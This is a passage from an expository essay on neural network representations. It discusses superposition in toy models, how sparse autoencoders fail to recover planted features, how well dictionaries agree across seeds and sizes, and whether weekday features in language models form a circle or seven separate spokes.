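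Errors also build up over several layers, so Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each step to push the readings back towards 0 or 1. They find that a simple classifier test is too weak to guarantee that a network can use a feature. A feature passes this test if some threshold on a dot product separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. Two features can each pass even when no layer can make "both are active" readable in this weak sense, because the gap between the two groups of inputs can be arbitrarily small. They therefore require every reading to be close to the correct value on every input. Separability should probably include this requirement if we want tokens that a network can compute with.

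They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise combination readable. If readability by an outsider were enough for explicit representation, an untrained network would explicitly represent hundreds of thousands of combinations, which is hard to believe. Dennett's definition avoids this conclusion because it requires the system itself to have a mechanism for reading them.

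Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, set limits on how much a network can compute in this way. They consider a network design that must be able to produce any list of pairwise combinations, in any order, depending on its weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold enough information to specify the list. A million weights of eight bits each hold 8 million bits, which is enough to specify any ordering of at most about 460,000 outputs. If the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, the number of outputs cannot grow quite as fast as the square of the width, whereas the number of features that the same layer can represent without computing them grows exponentially with the width.

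A layer may therefore have room for a huge number of distinguishable features but far too few weights to do something different with each of them. This limit applies to a design that must handle every list, though, and a particular list can require a much smaller network. Hänni and colleagues' scheme can use fewer units than Adler and Shavit's limit seems to allow because it always computes the same complete set of pairs.

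These results don't show that training finds such schemes. Shi and colleagues describe later studies that disagreed about a small example. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had units. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the task also accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

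Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it again handled half the features and dropped the others. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors across all 100 features. Each feature used between five and seven of the 50 units, and each unit handled 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the units that encode another, the largest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. The outputs were about a fifth too small, and the network had only one layer, so it did no further computation with them.

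## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary of features against the right answer. They can get around this by inventing features and building data out of them. Some train a small network on this data and look at how it arranges the features. Others train sparse autoencoders on it and count how many of the invented features the autoencoders recover.

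### A network with too few dimensions

The first approach comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration of superposition in a neural network. The inputs to their networks are lists of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. One can think of the first number as the strength of "dog" and the second as the strength of "French", though the numbers don't stand for anything.

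The network compresses the list $\mathbf{x}$ into a shorter list $\mathbf{h}$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network reads the feature back by taking a dot product with the same column and adding a constant. Training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to reduce the average of

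$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. At first it did this by putting features in opposed pairs, in which one feature's direction is the negative of the other's. A network without the ReLU never did this, however sparse the features were.

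A calculation with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. If "dog" and "French" share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, ReLU readers make errors only when both features are active, as in the earlier example of two features sharing one unit. The alternative is to drop "French", which means giving "dog" the whole dimension and always outputting the average value for "French". If the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the average loss is $p^2/3$ for sharing and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for dropping "French". Sharing is much worse if both features are always active (0.33 against 0.08), but if each is active 10% of the time, the loss from sharing is only about a ninth of the loss from dropping "French".

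Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' relative importance. At $p = 0.5$, sharing is the better option only if neither feature is more than 1.5 times as important as the other. At $p = 0.1$, the limit is 17.5 times. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of importances and sparsities. Across that range, they found an abrupt switch between using the dimension for one feature and sharing it between both, as a similar calculation of theirs had predicted.

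### Fractions of a dimension

With more dimensions, there are more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Here $W_i$ is column $i$ of $W$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is that column scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature $i$. The denominator adds up how much every feature, including feature $i$ itself, lies along feature $i$'s direction. A feature at right angles to all the others gets $D_i = 1$, and a feature the network has dropped gets 0.

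In an opposed pair, the two directions have a cosine of $-1$, so each feature gets $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ of a dimension. In a tetrahedron, four directions in three dimensions have cosines of $-1/3$ with one another, so each feature gets $1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4$. In a pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.309 with the two nearest directions and −0.809 with the other two, so each feature gets $1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5$. These shares add up to the number of dimensions. For example, the pentagon's five features have 2/5 of a dimension each, which adds up to the two dimensions of a plane.

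The features in the trained networks clustered at these fractions and a few others, such as 2/3 for a triangle. They formed small groups, each at right angles to the rest, so a feature interfered only with others in its own group. Thirty dimensions could hold ten tetrahedra, for example, or fifteen pentagons with 75 features in total.

So whether a feature has a dimension to itself is a matter of degree. This is awkward for O'Brien and Opie's requirement that the resources encoding one item differ from those encoding any other, because it's hard to see why 3/4 of a dimension should be enough and 2/5 too little. The fraction does affect how well features can be read out when they are active together. If two features in a tetrahedron are active with strength 1, the dot product for each is still 2/3, whereas in an opposed pair they cancel completely. But all these arrangements work well if features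 are rarely active together. Even the pentagon, in which two active features can produce the same vector as a third, is reasonable if each feature is active 5% of the time, since two or more are then active together on only about 2% of inputs.

A feature's share of a dimension also depends on the other features in the training data. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon and changed how often one of them was active. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction when it was more common and toward it when it was rarer. When it was rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four features in two opposed pairs. Each of the four went from 2/5 of a dimension to 1/2, although only the fifth feature's frequency had been changed.

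After training, the directions don't change with the network's inputs. But two networks could differ in how distinctly they represent the same feature because one was trained on more French text.

Whether a feature gets its own unit also depends on the data. In another version of the network, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the compressed list, which makes the units' axes special. With ten features and five units, many units represented a single feature when features were often active, and more units were shared as features became active less often. Some networks had both single-feature and shared units.

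These networks show that training can produce features that share dimensions but that the network can still read individually. In that respect they satisfy Dennett's definition better than most examples, since the output for "dog" is a mechanism for reading "dog". But the loss function rewarded the network for restoring each planted feature separately, so it had a reader for each feature by design. Language models are not trained to restore a given list of features. Elhage and colleagues also thought the geometry seemed almost too elegant and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

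The features that the experimenter planted describe the training data, but the network doesn't always represent each of them separately. When two features always occurred together, with strengths that varied independently, and there wasn't room for both, the network kept one direction for their sum and ignored their difference. Anyone who reported a separate token for each feature in the compressed list would have been wrong.

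### Good copies from the wrong parts

Researchers usually test autoencoders on activation vectors that they generate without a network, by adding up planted directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a strict standard for success. The latents must equal the planted features, although their order can differ and there can be extra latents that stay at zero. Most tests use a looser standard, under which a feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction.

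In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Their autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the planted features, which nobody could guarantee with a language model. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for always guessing the average vector.

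When all the features were equally common, a small difference in design had a large effect. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps exactly the 20 most active latents for each vector, recovered 99.9% of the features. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps an average of 20 per vector across a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, counting any cosine above 0.8 as a recovery, though it still explained about 67% of the variance.

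Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs in a more realistic version of the experiment, where the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Much of this gap comes from counting rare and common features equally. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing more than 90% of the features.

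That doesn't explain the TopK result. The most common 43% of features produce over 98% of the activity, yet TopK explained no more of the variance than the others did. It had probably found many of the right directions but often picked the wrong latents for a given vector. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, a dot product has a typical error of about $\sqrt{20}\times 0.1 \approx 0.45$, against a signal of 1. Even a reader with the exact directions would wrongly detect hundreds of absent features at a threshold of 0.5. So these features have definite directions, which TopK can largely find, but simple readers can't separate them.

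Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their space was also unusually crowded. An activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even 160 active features with random directions would produce a typical error of only about 0.26.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found that autoencoders can explain far more than 71% of the variance, reconstructing their inputs almost perfectly, and still learn hardly any of the right features. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with between four and eight active on average, and some features could occur only when a "parent" feature did. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all the features. In the best of the ten settings, they matched an average of 3.6% of the features, using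 a strict cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. The median feature's best cosine similarity was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with roughly 0.35 for a random dictionary.

The copies were good because the autoencoders used far too many latents. On average, between 75 and 123 were active at once, counting even extremely faint activity. That many directions can rebuild almost any vector in a 64-dimensional space, whether or not they mean anything. The latents reproduce the whole without being its meaningful parts, like Grindrod's strips of paper.

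Plascencia used the original type of autoencoder, with a penalty on total activity, so newer designs may do better. The result is still a reason for caution in applying the uniqueness theorems to trained dictionaries, because the theorems describe the best possible dictionaries, not the ones training finds. In a simple case with two features, theory predicts that the dictionary with the lowest loss merges a parent feature with its child. None of the 200 autoencoders merged features this way, which suggests that training hadn't reached the best solution. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it.

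### Features that occur together

An autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct its inputs better when a latent points in the wrong direction. Suppose it has only one latent for "dog" and "poodle", whose directions are orthogonal. "Dog" occurs alone on 30% of inputs, and both occur on another 10%, always with strength 1. A latent that points exactly along "dog" reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the "poodle" part of the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards "poodle" lowers the error to 0.07, because it adds less error on the inputs with "dog" alone than it removes on the inputs with both.

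In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single latent on two planted features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When one feature occurred only with the other, the latent mixed them. When the features tended not to occur together, it learned one feature minus a little of the other. The paper calls this mixing feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent it, because the penalty depends on how active the latent is, and mixing the features this way didn't make the latent active more often.

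Hedging happens when there are too few latents. With a latent for each feature, the autoencoders learned positively and negatively correlated features correctly, but parent and child features led to absorption instead. Enlarging the dictionary worsens absorption and shrinking it worsens hedging, so there may be no size that avoids both. This matters for the demand that features form a determinate set, because the dictionary changed with the number of latents even though the planted set was determinate. Disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes therefore doesn't show that a network has no definite features.

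Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested the same problems on a larger scale. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features formed hierarchies in which a child was active only when its parent was, and siblings were never active together. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

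Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each latent an F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is active on exactly the inputs that contain its feature. The Matryoshka autoencoder scored highest, at about 0.88, although it reconstructed the vectors relatively poorly. Linear probes trained using the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a weighted sum and a threshold can read these features very accurately. Where the autoencoders scored lower than the probes, they had failed to isolate features that could be read from the vectors.

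The Matching Pursuit autoencoder had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. It picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, which makes its encoder more powerful than an ordinary one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. The better reconstruction apparently came from using accidental overlaps between directions. This is a counterexample to Klindt and colleagues' suggestion that more powerful encoders recover more features.

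| | Features and dimensions | Reconstruction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies, BatchTopK | 3,200 in 100 | About 67% of variance | 3 features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, varied frequencies, TopK | 3,200 in 100 | About 71% of variance | 43% of features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, varied frequencies, other designs | 3,200 in 100 | About 71% of variance | 7–9% of features |
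| Plascencia, best setting | 256 in 64 | Nearly perfect | 3.6% of features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka | 16,384 in 768 | Poor for the benchmark | F1 of about 0.88 |

The recovery figures aren't directly comparable, since the tests use different standards, but none of them would be easy to guess from the reconstruction.

### Using the answer key

Researchers can measure an autoencoder's errors exactly when they have planted the features themselves, so they can use planted features to test the scores they rely on when the features are unknown. Chanin (2026) checked several such scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One uses a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after the latents most closely linked to gender are removed. On planted features, better autoencoders tended to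 score worse on a version that removes many latents. On a real model, the score fell as training went on. A good score on this test would therefore be poor evidence that an autoencoder had found a model's features.

It's harder to draw conclusions about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a best case, since the vectors really are sums of sparse features, and argue that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable if the planted features are no more crowded or correlated than those in a real model, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Success on planted features transfers even less reliably. TopK did far better than its rivals on them, but when Korznikov and colleagues tried it on a language model, versions with some parts frozen at random values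 scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Like the uniqueness theorems, these tests assume that activation vectors are sums of sparse directions, which a sceptic about features would dispute. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some information lies along circles, which have no single direction to recover, and that dictionaries leave a dense remainder. A dictionary of sparse directions could therefore be incomplete however well it was trained, though neither finding refutes superposition.

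Some indirect evidence suggests that the planted data resemble language model activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found several patterns in their benchmark that researchers had already seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat autoencoders at detecting features. One would expect these patterns if language models were built from sparse, correlated features, but other kinds of structure might produce them too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose testing this by generating data under rival hypotheses and seeing which best reproduces how autoencoders behave on language models.

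## Repeatability studies of features found in language models

Researchers can check a language model's dictionary against other dictionaries for the same model, since there is no list of planted features to compare it with. If the model has a definite set of features and autoencoders recover it, then autoencoders with different numbers of latents or different random initializations should find much the same directions, apart from any that the smaller ones have no room for.

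Agreement between two autoencoders wouldn't prove that the directions they find are the model's own, because both can be wrong in the same way. Feature hedging, for example, can pull every small dictionary towards the same wrong direction. Disagreement wouldn't prove that the model lacks a definite set of features either, as the tests with planted features showed.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

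In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes and argued that the typical latent is interpretable to a person, and clearly more interpretable than the units. But they noticed that latents split as the dictionary grew. One latent in a small dictionary was active on base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits, and one for stretches of base64 that encode ordinary text.

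This needn't be a problem. The three finer latents could be the real features, and the coarse latent an imprecise version of them. Or the coarse latent could be the feature the model uses. If a larger dictionary separates letters from digits, their activation vectors must differ, but later layers may not use that difference.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would recover the true list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They used eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

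Their first method, stitching, moves latents between dictionaries. They add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure how well the smaller one reconstructs the activation vectors. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice, so they can instead replace the old counterparts with the new latent. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sort the latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counts as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

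By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary did noticeably worse on that phrase. Its squared error was 0.59 higher when the latent was active than when it wasn't, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

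This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it is compatible with a definite set of features, just as a pocket dictionary's omissions are no evidence against a definite set of English words. Incompleteness doesn't explain other latents as easily. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be close to both "blue" and "square". So a larger dictionary merges some of the smaller one's latents, as well as adding new ones and dividing others more finely.

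To investigate the merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary of 49,152 GPT-2 directions, treating each as if it were an activation vector. The second autoencoder learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given the labels of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked out that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

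The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, so the decomposition probably reflects something real about the activations. But on average, the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise, information the second autoencoder was too small to capture, or whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German scientist. If the "Einstein" direction were only a sum of the others, it would be no more of a token than "French dog" was in the plane.

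Uniqueness matters more for explicitness than the other two properties. A token needn't be atomic, as the "bachelor" example showed, and an incomplete list of the model's tokens can still be right about the ones it includes. But without uniqueness, there would be no fact about whether the model has one token for Einstein or several.

### Words that start with L

Larger dictionaries also have more trouble with general features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which anyone can check.

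Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" along orthogonal directions, and both have strength 1 when the word is "lion". Two correct latents would have a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with an activity of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The dictionary then has a "lion" latent that also encodes the first letter, and a "starts with L" latent that is active on "lake" and "lemon" but not on "lion". The specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. The label "starts with L" doesn't reveal this exception, even though it fits almost every word that activates the latent.

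To measure the problem, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a first letter from only a few latents. If two latents do much better than one, the dictionary has split the letter between them. The dictionary split L this way, but for N a single latent did about as well as two. After allowing for such splits, they measured absorption in dictionaries with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

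Absorption makes the dictionary misleading without changing the model. In the example, "lion" is missing from the researcher's list, but its vector still has a dot product of exactly 1 with the "starts with L" direction, so a later layer can read its first letter as easily as it can for "lake". A linear classifier trained on the activations could also find that direction.

### Changing only the random seed

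Some disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes is natural, because they divide what they represent into different numbers of features. Disagreement is more surprising between dictionaries of the same size trained on the same data. A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed.

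They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that matches the two sets one to one and maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which read the latents, and once on the decoder directions, which write them. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

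Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off well above zero.

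These numbers are low for a method meant to find the model's features, but they are far above chance. Pythia's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and among 32,768 random directions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.16, so thousands of pairs above 0.7 can't be a coincidence. The cosines also formed two groups, one high and one low, with few in between. It looks more like the method succeeded for some directions and failed for others than like it located all of them imprecisely.

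The latents without a partner, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear even though they were absent from the other run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words, and the alignment between the two was 0.10.

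Absorption is probably not the main reason the seeds disagree. It gets less common when more latents can be active at once, but the seeds agreed less in that case. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so different starting points lead to different ones. This explains how the dictionaries can differ, but not whether one of them is closer to the truth.

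### How much agreement is possible?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up on consistency too early. They also paired the latents of independently trained dictionaries, for Pythia 160M among other models, and reported an average cosine of 0.80. This average can't be compared directly with the 42%, which is a share of latents, but in one of their comparisons 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. They used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, worked at a different place in the model, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, all of which would raise these figures.

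Features that were active more often matched their partners more closely. The average cosine between paired latents was 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens and 0.51 for those active at most 2.4 times per million. Pairs with more similar directions also had more similar meanings, as judged by a language model that rated the similarity of their explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for the pairs with the highest cosines and 1.7 for those with the lowest.

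Song and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about interpreting disagreement between runs. In one of their tests with planted features, the autoencoders had 160 latents for 80 features. The dictionaries contained close matches for the planted features, with an average cosine of 0.95, but their average cosine with one another was only 0.77 because the spare latents learned different directions in each run. A language model's dictionary might likewise contain the right directions along with many others that vary from run to run.

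Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured which individual latents vary between training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and counted how often each latent had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They classed 52% of latents as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

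Unstable latents more often responded to the spelling or punctuation of the text, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often had to do with phrases, grammatical roles or topics. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues also replaced GPT-2's activation vectors with the autoencoder's copies, leaving out some of the latents, and measured how much worse its predictions became. Leaving out unstable latents worsened predictions much less than leaving out stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often.

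The design of the autoencoder makes a large difference. These are some of the results for GPT-2, with a similar number of latents active in each case:

| Design | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
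| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

GPT-2 was the same in all four rows, so the amount of disagreement can't simply measure how indeterminate its features are. But the most repeatable design isn't necessarily the most accurate. It reconstructed the activations worst, and in a small test with planted features, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered those features much better than the original design did (0.97 against 0.63). Findings also differ on which design is more repeatable. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent on Pythia, while both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found the original design more stable on GPT-2.

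With more training, the unstable share of the TopK latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Researchers have tried several ways to raise agreement, including tying latents to typical data points, putting them in a fixed order, and training on text the model itself has written. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary dictionary. This result is more informative than the finding that the latents recurred again, which is expected because they were chosen for recurring. The further training also moved some of them towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions are of some use.

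Gerasimov and colleagues think that the unstable latents of different runs are often different ways of dividing up the same subspace of the activation space, much as two people can agree on where the floor of a room is and still draw different axes on it. In support of this, they found that the subspace spanned by the unstable latents in one run also fitted the unstable latents in other runs well. But by their measure, the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, or some 450 to 500 dimensions in GPT-2, so agreement about it is much weaker evidence than agreement about a plane would be.

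They also reproduced the effect with planted features, by crowding 20 of 100 features into one plane of a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the crowded ones reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A network would also have trouble separating the crowded features, because twenty directions in a plane interfere with each other even more than the pentagon's five. One could blame the autoencoders for missing them, since the planted features were definite, but these features would fail the demand for separability even if someone could find their directions.

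### Networks that have learned nothing

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so it makes a good control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on such models and found that the latents could still receive plausible automatic explanations.

Even random weights usually turn different words into different activation vectors, so a latent can respond reliably to one word, and a correct explanation will mention that word. A good explanation may therefore describe a pattern in the text that the model merely passes along and has not learned to use, as with the wide random layer described earlier.

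To address this problem, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents again had high-scoring explanations, but most of the stable latents disappeared, and this held across a wide range of cosine thresholds. So repeatability can reveal something that explanation scores do not. The stable latents must depend on what GPT-2 learned, not only on the text or on the way autoencoders work. It doesn't follow that GPT-2 uses each of them separately, because training could also produce repeatable patterns that later layers use only in combination.

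### The circle of weekdays

All of these comparisons assume that a feature is a single direction with a variable strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that don't fit this assumption. In GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the vectors for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. Months do the same, and so do the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

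Neither the horizontal nor the vertical coordinate of the circle is a sensible feature by itself. If Monday is at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday are each 51 degrees from it, on opposite sides. They have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, and differ only in their vertical coordinates.

Any two features together form a two-dimensional pattern, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a real two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can divide it into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog of the second. A feature that can't be divided in either way is irreducible. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how closely a feature fits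 them. The weekday circle scored as harder to divide than typical groups of latents.

Circular features have been found by grouping autoencoder latents with similar directions. An autoencoder could cover a plane with very few latents, but it would then need more than one of them for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it tends to learn many latents that point to different places around the circle. If the model used every point on the circle, there would be no natural number of latents, because adding more would keep reducing the error. With seven evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the squared error would be up to 19% of the squared length of the vector. With 14 latents it would be up to 5%, and with 28 about 1%.

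Circles therefore give a simple reason for latents to split, but they explain the orphans much less well. A cosine threshold of 0.7 lets latents match when they are up to about 45 degrees apart, so two dictionaries with only four evenly spaced latents each would match all the way around the circle, however they were rotated. Features with many more dimensions could produce orphans, because it takes far more latents to come within 45 degrees of every direction (thousands in 20 dimensions). Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bhalla and colleagues, who argue that several different sets of latents can describe a multidimensional concept equally well, so one should expect different seeds to produce different sets.

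### Seven points or a ring?

Other researchers have since reported many more curved arrangements, such as a helix for numbers and shapes for colours, places and degrees of belief. Researchers usually assume that every point on such a curve means something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this assumption for the weekdays and concluded that the circle in Llama 3.1 8B behaves more like seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

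They drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days and moved the model's early-layer activation along it in equal steps. The later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, like a switch with seven positions. If the curve were a continuous scale, equal steps should have had roughly equal effects. The pattern also extended inwards and outwards from the curve, which is why they speak of spokes.

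Time of day is an obvious candidate for what the gaps between days could represent, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases about time shift the vector towards a neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to the next one changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

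Sentences that left the day uncertain didn't produce vectors in the gaps either. With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. Ordinary text also left the gaps empty. In more than 30,000 excerpts from the web, each day's vectors were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

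This is strong evidence about weekdays, with some reservations. It isn't certain that low sensitivity marks the states a model uses, and part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the seven weekday words that the model can output. Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes when they moved along the curve, but Gupta and colleagues found them only when they made the change close to the output, where little further processing remains. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that weekdays are a poor guide to colour or temperature because there are only seven of them.

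If they are right, the weekdays are closer to ordinary features than they first seemed. Each spoke is a direction, the distance along it is the feature's strength, and seven spokes in a plane are much like the pentagon that small networks learn. The model would have seven features in two dimensions, and they would rarely interfere with each other because a word names only one day.

A model can also contain a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. But Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, in which a model arranges such concepts in a circle but doesn't use it for the calculation. They also cite evidence that correlations in the training data can produce circles. A clear shape in the activations is therefore no better evidence of what the model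 uses than a sensible label is.

### Counting tokens that vary continuously

Some features surely take continuous values, but they can still be tokens even though their values can be divided without limit. An ordinary feature such as "dog" can be active with strength 3 or 2.9, and nobody would count these as tokens of different representations. Similarly, the column in a thermometer is one object however many heights it can have. The number of tokens depends on how many things can vary separately, not on how many values each can take.

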